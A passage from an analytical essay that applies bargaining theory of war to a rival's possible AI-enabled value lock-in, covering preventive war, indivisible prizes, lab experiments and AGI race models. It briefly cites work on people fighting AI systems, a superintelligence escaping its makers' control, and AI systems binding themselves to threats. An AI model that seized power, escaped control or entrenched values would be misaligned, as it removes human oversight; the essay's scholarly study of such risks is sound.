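In the example, V is 20 and F and G are both 8, so peace saves 4. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.4, B's rises to 0.6 and G′ is 9.6. The left side is then 0.95 × 9.6 − 8, or 1.12, which is less than 4. The war at 0.4 was therefore avoidable, and happened because B could not be trusted to leave A more than the bare minimum. With lock-in, B gets the whole future without a fight, so G′ is 20 and the left side is 11, which is more than 4, and no negotiation can prevent war.

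| A's chance in a later war | Best peace for A if B later leaves it the minimum | Best peace for A if B later keeps only what it could win by force | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.6 | 12.4 | 8 |
| 40% | 7.08 | 10.88 | 8 |
| 0%, and B would still have to fight | 1 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 0%, and lock-in costs B nothing | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The two middle columns differ a lot until the last row. With a generous B, war is certain only once A's later chance falls below about 21%, rather than 46%. The third row also matters because if B could win only through a destructive war, it would have some reason to settle and could credibly leave A something to avoid that war. If B could lock in its values without any losses, it would have no such reason, and its offer would lose that credibility.

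Powell showed that the same condition covers the temptation to strike first. If A would win 65% of the time by attacking and 35% of the time by waiting to be attacked, then each time A negotiates, it gives B an advantage of 30 percentage points. If war destroys 20% and the actors are very patient, an advantage of 25 points is enough to rule out every stable settlement. Pre-emptive and preventive wars can therefore have the same cause, even though power shifts within minutes in the first and over years in the second. Fearon thought the preventive motive was more important in practice, although he doubted that it alone had caused the war of 1914.

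War can also become attractive when power isn't shifting. The numbers above leave out the cost of deterrence, which both sides have to pay in every period. If their combined military spending took more than 20% of everything they had, a war that destroyed 20% and ended the rivalry would leave more to share than peace would. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wrote that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely became too great, America might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". A could face similar costs if it had to guard against secret lock-in projects forever.

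### What has to be true for A to fight

The 90% figure is so high because the example assumes A gets nothing once B is dominant. B could instead match the value of war to A by giving A all of the present period and about 37% of each later one. B would keep 12, more than the 8 it could expect from a war. But once B was dominant, it would have no need to keep giving A its share.

B might compensate A anyway if it cared about A's people or shared some of A's values. It therefore matters a great deal how bad B's values look to A. *Hedging for Better Bets*, which models rising and declining states, concludes that preventive war can be rational only when the declining side knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. Guarantees by B could also help, though *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that they are hardest to make credible when rivals are very confident both that B will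 gain a decisive advantage and that B will use it against them.

A may choose to fight even if B probably won't achieve lock-in. Suppose B has some chance of achieving it next period, and that if B fails, the odds in a war stay even permanently. If B will later leave A the bare minimum, A fights once the chance of lock-in reaches about 8%. If B will later keep only what it could win by force, the threshold rises to about 39%.

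Published guesses fall on both sides of these numbers. Delaney puts the chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. One reader who looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because secure nuclear forces are so hard to defeat. The same reader expected governments to be sceptical too, and their opinion is the one that matters here because they would decide whether to fight. A government may not believe a decisive advantage is possible if it has never seen one.

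Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give some reasons for such doubts. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, the available tests are imprecise, and espionage might make any lead short-lived. But they don't think uncertainty is safe, because two governments that read the same evidence differently might both expect to win a war. Disagreement about who would win would then again be a reason to fight, in addition to the commitment problem.

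*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), which adds a bond market to the standard bargaining model, finds that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Because lock-in is about as extreme as a shift can be, a small chance of it may be more dangerous than a good chance of a moderate shift.

In the example, victory removes the threat to A permanently, but destroying some data centres would more likely only delay the lock-in, since B would keep its engineers and gain a grievance. A delay could still be worth fighting for. Suppose a strike was certain to postpone the lock-in, destroyed 20% of everything, and left A with half of the rest in the meantime. Three periods of this, including the present one, would be worth slightly more to A than the single period B could offer for peace. But this assumes that B's retaliation wouldn't push the destruction above 20%,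 and a nuclear-armed B could do that.

The example also treats B's rise as something that just happens, but Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. If A can see such an investment perfectly, A can deter B from making it by threatening war. In the example, B can get up to 12 from peace if the odds stay at 50%, but only 8 from the war that would follow if it openly started a lock-in project.

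Secrecy changes B's calculation, because a project that A never noticed would be worth almost 20 to B. Even if discovery meant certain war, B would gain on average by trying if its chance of escaping notice was at least a little over a third. A can work this out too, and Debs and Monteiro show that it may then attack without conclusive evidence, even if B had no such project. B couldn't easily prove its innocence, since it would want large data centres whatever its aims.

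Such a war would require many conditions to be met, and some analysts think it unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought an attack relatively more likely to come from a state that already had a monopoly on AGI and wanted to keep it. In that case, B would be the one to strike, because A was catching up.

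### Could they divide the prize or draw lots?

A simpler explanation for why A and B might fight is that they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. If only one set of values can govern the world forever, one side will get everything and the other nothing, so they cannot compromise.

Fearon accepted that indivisible prizes could cause war in principle, but he doubted that many real disputes were of this kind. Most involve several issues, so one side can give way on one in return for another. Governments can also pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Presumably nobody thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate before the Franco-Prussian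 War, but that was because of convention and domestic politics, and had little to do with whether a throne could be shared.

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and the two sides could hold another one with the same odds and avoid the destruction. In the example, A and B could toss a coin for the whole future, which would be worth 10 to each instead of 8. Powell compares this to two firms that settle a contract dispute by arbitration because a court case would cost more. Arbitration works only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

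This convincingly answers the claim that no better deal exists, but it doesn't help A and B much. Suppose they toss the coin today and the winner gets to lock in its values. If A loses, it can accept 0 or start a war worth 8, so it starts the war. If B loses, it can keep its AI project running and take everything next period. Each can see that the other won't honour a loss, so neither has a reason to honour its own. Taking turns fails even sooner, because an actor that could lock in its values during the first turn would never have to give up the second.

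Side payments are limited instead by B's present resources. B can hand over money or territory today, while A can still enforce the bargain, but it would have to hand over 8 to match the value of war, and the present period contains only 1. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* treats borrowing the rest as a real possibility, because in its model war occurs when there are too few resources to compensate the declining side. It also finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. An ordinary rising power with good credit might therefore be able to borrow enough to avoid war. A power on the verge of permanent dominance would find it harder to borrow, because it could refuse to repay its foreign lenders as easily as it could break its promises to A. It could also take back whatever it had given A, unless A had already used it up.

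A better concession would be a share of B's new strength. Fearon noted that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. B might likewise give A access to its chips and its best AI systems. If this kept A's chance of winning a later war above 46%, B could keep the peace even while leaving A the bare minimum, and A wouldn't have to trust B. But B would have to give up the lead it was working toward before it could use it.

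Concessions that shift power can also backfire, because the side that gains power can use it to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared this would happen, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Bargaining over AI could run into the same problem. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that in a conflict between people and AI systems, any compromise that allows the systems some self-improvement also gives them some extra power. The same would be true of a treaty that let B continue a limited version of its project.

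Whether this leads to war depends on how suddenly power shifts. In a related model that Powell discusses, concessions cause no war as long as each one changes the odds only slightly, but a large jump in the odds can. Goldstein expects AI to cause such jumps, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as systems grow and because AI can speed up AI research. Powell wondered whether shifts as large as his condition requires are common, since a state that is falling behind can usually put more of its resources into arms. But building up arms takes time, which a sudden jump would not allow.

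A slow decline, by contrast, could reduce A's chance of winning a war to zero without A ever fighting one. Suppose that chance starts at 50% and falls by two percentage points each period, until after 25 periods B can lock in its values unopposed. B can keep A from fighting throughout by giving it about 70% of the first period's value and gradually less after that. A would never do better by fighting. In effect, it would trade away its influence over the future for a shrinking share of the present, and B would eventually decide everything.

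## Does it matter that the loss is permanent and concerns values?

Rivals who expect to deal with each other again usually have a reason to keep their bargains. If B cheats today, A can refuse to cooperate tomorrow. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised the term *shadow of the future* for the weight that actors give to later payoffs compared with present ones. On the usual view, cooperation is easier when actors give later payoffs more weight.

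The reasoning comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round A and B each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, both would cheat. Over many rounds, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then never cooperate again. With δ again as the discount factor, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good once δ reaches 0.5, so two patient rivals can keep a bargain without a court to enforce it.

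Early experiments gave mixed support to this idea, but the economist Pedro Dal Bó (2005) found that students cooperated more when another round was more likely. He also compared these games with games of a known length that lasted equally long on average, and showed that the prospect of continuing, rather than the number of rounds alone, explained the result.

All of this assumes that a victim can still punish. McBride and Skaperdas point out that a side that has lost for good can't do anything to the winner in later rounds. A can threaten to retaliate if B breaks a trade deal, but A can't carry out that threat if B has already locked in its values for the whole world.

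### Why a lasting victory reverses the effect

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that caring more about the future can make war more likely when victory brings a lasting advantage. In their model, a side that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow, so the rewards of victory compound. If the two sides settle, they divide what is available now but give up the chance of a permanent advantage. The more they care about the future, the more that chance is worth to them.

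In the later model by McBride and Skaperdas, two equally strong sides share a prize in every period, and both have to pay for arms to protect their share. A war destroys part of one period's prize, but it also eliminates the loser, so the winner takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

Suppose war destroys an amount D once, while peace requires the two sides to spend a combined E on arms in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, that spending has a present value of Eδ/(1 − δ). If δ is above D/(D + E), the spending exceeds D, and no way of sharing the prize will satisfy both sides.

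Unlike in Fearon's and Powell's models, neither side is rising in power, and even unlimited borrowing wouldn't prevent the war. Only an enforceable agreement to spend less on arms would. Patience can also increase spending on arms. If war destroys half of one period's prize, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases what the two sides are fighting over from 9.5 to 19.5 times that prize. When both sides choose how much to spend on arms, their spending rises in the same proportion.

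McBride and Skaperdas think this helps explain why the Allies pressed for total victory in the Second World War even though Japan was already seeking terms. The Allies wanted to rule out a comeback like Germany's after the First World War.

### Two laboratory tests

To test the prediction, McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. The software matched each student with a series of partners. Before the first round of each match, the students chose "split" or "flip", and that choice settled the rest of the match. The prize was 100 points per round, and each student paid 30 points for arms, which the instructions neutrally called a standard fee.

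If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the students knew it before they chose. They took home about $30 on average.

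| Chance of another round | Average points from peace | Average points from conflict | Students choosing conflict | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more often when there was a future to fight over. Peace was even rarer than their individual choices suggest, because one student could start a conflict alone. But raising the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions. Five of the 72 students never chose conflict, three always did, and 39 strictly followed the predicted pattern. Those who could explain the logic afterwards were much more likely to have followed it.

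Tingley's experiment in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) is closer to A and B's situation, because one player is rising. It also used 72 students. In each round, the rising player offered the declining player a share of $1. If the declining player refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The declining player had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only a 30% chance from the second round on.

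Half of the students played with a 30% chance of another round and half with a 70% chance. With the lower chance, fighting at once was worth 80 cents on average to the declining player, and the best credible peace was worth about $1.07. With the higher chance, fighting was worth about $2.13 and the best peace about $1.56. The theory therefore predicted peace in the 30% group and war in the 70% group.

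The results were in the predicted direction but much less clear-cut. On their first run through the game, the two groups refused first-round offers at about the same rate, 55% with the short future and 54% with the long one. On the second run, the rates were 51% and 63%, which is still only weak evidence of a difference. The gap was clearer for generous offers. On the second run, students refused 35% of offers of 70 cents or more with the short future and 61% with the long one.

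Players in the peaceful group refused many offers, partly because the offers were too low. A rising player needed to offer about 73 cents to keep the peace, but the average offer was 56 cents on the first run and 63 on the second. Tingley thinks the students were learning, since offers and refusals both moved closer to the theory's predictions with practice. A group of students in a game theory course refused somewhat more often after a lecture on repeated games, but that difference could easily have been chance.

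### What students can show about states

These experiments are most useful for showing the direction of an effect. Historians can't easily measure how much a past leader cared about the future, let alone vary it while keeping everything else the same, but Tingley could do both in the laboratory. He knew of no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students, though he suggested repeating the test with military officers.

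The conflict rates themselves are weak evidence about states, because they depend on the rules. For example, McBride and Skaperdas set arms at 60% of the prize, but they note that countries spent about 2.5% of their national income on their militaries in 2007. If arms took up 2.5% of the prize and war still destroyed 30% of one period's prize, the level of patience at which war becomes worthwhile would rise from 0.33 to 0.92. If war instead destroyed a whole period's prize, that level would be about 0.98.

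It also matters whether the damage is permanent. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith, Houser and colleagues, 2014) assumes that whatever a war destroys is lost for good. Peace is then the better choice, however long the future is, if war would destroy a larger share of the prize than the two sides spend on arms. If war would destroy a smaller share, a long enough future still makes war the better choice. In the paper's experiment, students cooperated nearly a third more often when heavier arms made war more destructive than when the amount of damage was fixed.

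Talking and meeting again can help too. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a two-stage game with 470 students in Nanjing. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20, with an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting normally cost each player 5 tokens, so a first-stage war was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, one more than the rising player could offer in that stage.

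| Version of the game | What theory predicts | First-stage wars |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 57% |
| Declining player's first chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player can bind itself to its second offer | Peace | 44% |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 29% |
| The same two players meet for 20 rounds | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 27% |
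| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 72% |

The students often kept the peace when theory predicted war, and often fought when they didn't need to. Messages reduced war more than binding promises did, even though players could break promises made in them. The result for repeated meetings doesn't carry over to lock-in, because a player who lost a war in one round started the next as strong as before. The prospect of meeting again could therefore still encourage peace, as it usually does in repeated games.

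Expecting a good future can also calm rivals if no single fight decides who gets it. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which power shifted gradually from one player to the other over 21 rounds, and winning a fight brought a larger share of that round's prize only. Players fought least when the prize grew and most when it shrank, although standard theory predicted the same amount of conflict whether it grew, shrank or stayed constant. Expecting AI to bring great wealth might make people more peaceful, as long as they don't also expect the first winner to keep it all.

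None of these students stood to lose their country or way of life. As Abbink and colleagues say, losing a few yuan is not like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The experiments show that people can respond to the prospect of a lasting monetary advantage, but they don't show how much A's leaders would sacrifice to prevent a world run on B's values.

### How long the loss has to last

In the last section's example, war was worth 8 to A, and peace was worth only 1 if B then ruled forever and left A nothing. But B's rule doesn't have to be permanent for A to prefer war. Suppose it lasts for a limited number of periods, after which the two share everything equally again. If A values each period at 95% of the one before, six periods of B's rule are enough to make war the better choice for A. At 99%, it takes 24 periods.

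If A values each period at 95% of the one before, everything after the hundredth period makes up only 0.6% of the future's total value. A government that discounts like this would find a century of foreign rule almost as bad as permanent foreign rule. Strict permanence adds much to the motive for war only if A cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present.

Permanence may matter little to heads of government. Tingley quotes the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who think that political leaders generally have short time horizons, especially in democracies, and so have less reason to use force against a future threat. But McBride and Skaperdas suggest that leading participants in ethnic and religious conflicts often care a great deal about the future, because they identify with the future of their group or with religious salvation. Permanence may therefore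 matter most to the people most committed to their values.

### How bad a world run on B's values would be

In the example so far, a world run by B is worth nothing to A. Let s be how good A finds such a world, on a scale where a world run on A's own values is 1. If s is 0.5, A thinks B's world would be half as good as its own.

Peace gives A all of the present period and then B's world forever, which is worth 1 + 19s. If A fights a war that destroys 20% of everything, it has an even chance of living in its own world or B's afterwards, so fighting is worth 8 + 8s. A therefore prefers peace when s is above about 0.64. If war destroys 80%, fighting is worth 2 + 2s, and A prefers peace when s is above about 0.06.

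| Share of everything that war destroys | A keeps the peace if s is at least |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0 |

Greater patience changes these numbers only a little. If A values each period at 99% of the one before, the thresholds for wars that destroy 20% and 80% rise to 0.66 and 0.10. So even when the loss is permanent and A is very patient, A may have no reason to fight if it finds B's values tolerable or expects the war to be devastating.

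This result also depends on the war's damage being permanent. If war destroys 20% of the present period's value and everything then recovers, A keeps the peace only if s is at least 0.98. Even if war destroys all of the present period's value, the threshold is 0.89. An actor that thinks in millions of years might accept almost any war that people could recover from in exchange for slightly better values. This conclusion is disturbing, and it is a good reason to distrust leaders who reason about war on that timescale.

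At the other extreme, A may consider B's world worse than nothing, for example because it expects B to fill the world with suffering. Then s is negative. If s is below about −0.05, A would rather fight a war that destroyed everything than accept peace, so the threat of mutual destruction can't deter it.

The threshold also depends on how B would treat A after defeating it. The figure of 0.64 is based on the assumption that B's world would be equally good for A whether or not A had fought. If B would leave A nothing after a war but treat A better if A kept the peace, the threshold falls to 0.37.

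### Ideological distance

A has to guess s from what it can observe, and B's ideology is an obvious clue. The political scientist Mark Haas, in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), argued that leaders see other states as more threatening the further apart their ideologies are. They expect conflict with ideologically distant states, misread them, and fear that a rival's success will encourage the rival's sympathisers in their own country. In his account, Soviet and American leaders came to see each other as less dangerous at the end of the Cold War partly because Gorbachev's political beliefs had changed.

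John Owen, in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), counted about 200 cases since 1510 in which a state used force to promote a form of government in another country. They cluster in periods when people across many countries were divided over the same question, such as whether to be Catholic or Protestant, or whether to have a king. In such periods, a new regime in one country could give its neighbours an ally or an enemy.

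This suggests that A and B would be more likely to fight if they held very different ideologies, but ideology is only a rough guide to s. Hitler and Stalin signed a pact in 1939, while the Soviet Union and communist China fought over their border in 1969. Two nationalist governments may agree about almost everything except which nation should rule, and that one disagreement could make each find the other's victory intolerable. A liberal and a conservative may disagree about almost everything and each still prefer the other's world to a ruined one.

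The value of s can also differ greatly among people in the same country. Most of A's citizens might live comfortably under B, while A's leaders would lose their offices and perhaps their lives. If the leaders decide whether to fight, they may start a war that their citizens have much less reason to want.

### Whether reflection would bring them together

A and B may disagree now but expect to agree after learning more and hearing better arguments. Suppose A thinks there is a chance r that B, after winning, would reflect and reach the same values that A would reach on reflection. If B's world would otherwise be worth nothing to A, then s equals r. If war would destroy 20%, A would need to put the chance of agreement at 64% or more.

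MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks people are unlikely to home in on a near-best future even if they avoid catastrophe. He thinks this holds whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people may not find them or want to act on them. If there aren't, A can still care about what it would want after ideal reflection, but nothing guarantees that B would end up wanting the same.

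Agreement after reflection also helps only if B reflects before it locks in its values, or locks in a process that lets it keep reflecting. If B locks in its present values before reflecting, A has to judge those values.

### Values that are easily satisfied

Some values can be satisfied with limited resources. Suppose A mainly wants to preserve its own way of life in its own territory, and 1% of the world's resources would be enough. If B permanently leaves A that 1%, B gives up almost nothing, s is 1, and A has no reason to fight.

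Now suppose A wants as many people as possible to live by its values, and each additional person counts as much as the last. If B's part of the world is worth nothing to A, 1% of the resources raises s only to 0.01. B would have to leave A 64% of the resources to prevent a war that destroys 20%, or 37% if B would leave A nothing after a war. If both sides want as much as they can get, every concession to one is a loss to the other.

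Leaders with unlimited values can also see a pleasant world as a disaster. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and what most people would call utopia may be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best future we could achieve. If A's leaders think this way, they may give a low s to a world in which B makes everyone rich, healthy and free, because B uses the rest of the universe badly. Leaders who mainly want their people to live well would give the same world a high s.

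But being easily satisfied doesn't by itself make A peaceful. A still has to fight for its 1% if B refuses to give up even that much. A would also lose less from a war that destroyed 20% of the world's resources, because what remained would be more than it needed. Victory would be worth the full 20 to A instead of 16, so an even chance of winning would be worth 10 instead of 8.

### Does doubting one's own values help?

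An actor unsure of its values would probably be less willing to fight for them. A little doubt could be enough to prevent a devastating war, but preventing a less destructive one would take a lot. Suppose A is sure that either its own values or B's are right, that a world run on the right values is worth 1, and that any other world is worth 0. If A is 90% confident in its own values, it values B's world at 0.1 and its own at 0.9, so s is about 0.11. If war would destroy 20%, A keeps the peace only if its confidence is 61% or less. If war would destroy 80%, A keeps the peace at any confidence up to 94%.

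This kind of doubt helps because it makes A think better of B's values. But A could instead come to think that both sides are probably wrong. If its confidence in its own values falls from 90% to 30%, and its confidence in B's from 9% to 3%, s remains 0.1 and A has just as much reason to fight as before.

Doubt can even make A more willing to fight. MacAskill argues that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best achievable future would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. If A agrees and would use a victory to keep the question open, it might expect its own victory to lead to a future half as good as the best, and B's present values, fixed forever, to achieve only a tenth of the best. In that case s is 0.2, and A would fight a war that destroyed 20% or even half of everything.

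B's doubt about its own values helps more directly, because if B thinks it might be wrong, it has a reason not to lock those values in yet. If A knew that B had such doubts, it would have less to fear from B's lead. But A would need to know that B's doubts were real and would last after B won.

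## When would an actor entrench its own values early instead of attacking?

A power that fears its rival's lock-in can try to entrench its own values first instead of attacking. Suppose A could lock in its values for the whole world this year, while its rival B needs several more years to do the same. A could then end the danger without attacking B. But it would have to lock in the values it holds now, including any mistakes in them, just as a government that had done this in 1750 would probably have kept slavery.

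Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that people should put off lasting decisions until they know more about the world after AGI and have thought hard about their values. A may share this view and still lock in its values early, because it can keep thinking only until B acts.

### What waiting is worth

Businesses face a similar choice. A firm that can't undo an investment often does better to delay it while the prospects are unclear, since it can still decide not to invest. Economists call this freedom to wait a real option. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarises the standard theory, in which waiting is worth more when mistakes cost more.

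Suppose locking in now would secure 60% of what A would want after long reflection. If A waits, it will secure 100% if it finishes reflecting before B locks in, but only 10% if B locks in first. Let p be the chance that B locks in first. Waiting is then worth 100(1 − p) + 10p, or 100 − 90p, which is more than 60 as long as p is below 4/9, or about 44%.

| Entrenching now secures | A gets this if B locks in first | A should wait if p is below |
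|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 44% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 98% | 10% | 2% |

In the last row, A thinks it has almost nothing left to learn, so even a tiny risk from B is enough to make it entrench its values. The actors with the fewest doubts about their values are therefore the most likely to entrench early, whether or not their confidence is justified.

The 44% limit applies to the whole time A spends reflecting. If that takes ten years, B's chance of locking in has to stay below about 5.7% a year. A can also decide each year whether to keep reflecting. If B has a 5% chance of locking in each year and A could already secure 60%, A risks losing 50 points, so another year of reflection has to add at least 2.5 points to be worthwhile. Once A could secure 90%, it risks losing 80 points, so another year has to add at least 4. Since people usually learn more in the early years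 of an inquiry than in the later ones, A would probably lock in before it had finished reflecting.

### How rivalry uses up the value of waiting

B can make the same calculation, and each side's chance of being overtaken depends on what the other decides. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied this problem in a market with two firms. Suppose both would like to adopt a technology late, when it is cheaper, but the first to adopt gains an advantage. If one firm plans to adopt in year ten, the other does better by adopting just before that, which gives its rival a reason to move earlier still. This continues until being first is worth no more than being second, and by then the two firms have competed away the benefit of waiting. However, if the gain from moving first is small enough, both can adopt late.

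Later work added uncertainty about the value of the investment. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, notes that firms destroy value when they pre-empt each other, and works out when they can avoid it. If the prospects are uncertain enough, both firms may hold back, like marathon runners who pace each other and delay the sprint, a comparison Tan takes from the economist Helen Weeds.

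With global lock-in, the gain from moving first is unlikely to be small. Suppose A and B are equally fast, and each intends to lock in its values as soon as it has finished reflecting. B then has a 50% chance of finishing first, even though it has no plan to rush. That is above the 44% limit beyond which A does better by entrenching now than by waiting. If both wait, each has an expected payoff of 55. A can get 60 by entrenching now while B waits, so it does, and B does the same for the same reason. If both rush and each has an even chance of succeeding, each can expect only 35.

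If both sides were a little more tolerant, so that whichever side won would leave the loser more than 20% after reflecting instead of 10%, A would do better to wait as long as B waited too. The two would then be in a stag hunt, and each would only need to trust the other to wait.

*The Commitment Races problem*, an online post about AI systems that can bind themselves to threats, describes the same conflict between learning and moving first. Such systems would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing early. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. In the post's main example, two systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, their commitments force them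 into war.

A and B could also lock in an agreement together. Forethought argues for an early deal to share future resources, made while neither side knows who would win. Suppose each side would end up with 10,000 units of resources if it won and 1 if it lost. If each tenfold increase matters equally to them, an even chance of winning is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each side 5,000 is far better for both. Once the leader's chance of winning rises above about 92%, it would no longer prefer an even split, so they would need to agree before then.

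This deal leaves each side free to keep reflecting on how to use its share. But it works only if both sides care much less about each additional unit than about the one before. If A values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units and the deal only 5,000. Forethought regards enforcement as the main difficulty, because the deal would face the usual commitment problem.

### What models of the AI race assume

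Researchers have modelled races to build AGI much more than races to lock in values. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Racing to Ruin* why agreement should be so hard if both men mean what they said.

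One possible answer is that each would prefer to race even if the other paused. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, work out when this is true. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. In the RAND formula, A and B are payoffs and not the two rivals: the country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

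(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other doesn't. If c is larger than this gain, the two countries are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and a race are both stable. In either case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will bear the catastrophic risk anyway.

For example, suppose A is 100 and x is 0.2. If the second country can share most of the benefits, so that B is 80, mutual caution is stable when the cost is above 6. If the winner would lock in its values and leave the loser almost nothing, the cost has to be close to 30. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until someone builds AGI. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, caution can then last if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Caution may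 therefore break down just as AGI gets close.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. If so, rivals have reason to attack a state that is about to build it. The system would also be powerful enough to destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own country's government. A state that understood these risks would prefer not to race, as long as its rivals didn't.

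In one illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival will race. The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at only 2, which not every government would accept. A dictator, for example, might not mind a system that concentrates power at home.

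*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when rivals' incentives shift from racing to pausing. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing makes AI safe but slower. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C. For two equally capable states with fairly clear knowledge of what it takes to win, racing against a rival that has paused raises the chance of victory from 50% to 82%. The formulas then imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6, and that each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each should pause only if it trusts the other to pause.

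If one state is far enough ahead to win an equal contest 88% of the time, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the other state races, because rushing is its best chance of catching up. The greatest threat to a careful leader may therefore be a rival with little to lose.

Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when a player compares being first with being second. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and is 80% likely to be safe, and that the loser gets nothing. Being first is then better than being second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 37.5 when the harm from a catastrophe would be 100, or more than 262.5 when the harm would be 1,000. Tan calls the range between these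 two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 and the rival's system is only 70% likely to be safe, a player who thinks its own system is safer should deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing.

### Whether winning alone beats mutual restraint

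These models share much of their logic but rest on different assumptions about whether racing while the rival holds back is better than both sides holding back.

| Model | Does racing alone beat mutual restraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Only if the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost | Prisoner's dilemma if it does, coordination game if not |
| Katzke and Futerman | No | Trust dilemma |
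| Roussel and colleagues | Between equals, only if catastrophe isn't much worse than defeat | Race, trust dilemma or mutual pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Only while the risk of disaster is low | Once the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other does |
| Tan | Mutual restraint isn't possible, because the rival will deploy anyway | Race |

Tan's result doesn't contradict the RAND report, because Tan considers a player that assumes its rival will accelerate, while Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to race. If holding back could mean that nobody deployed AGI, the harm from a catastrophe would no longer cancel out.

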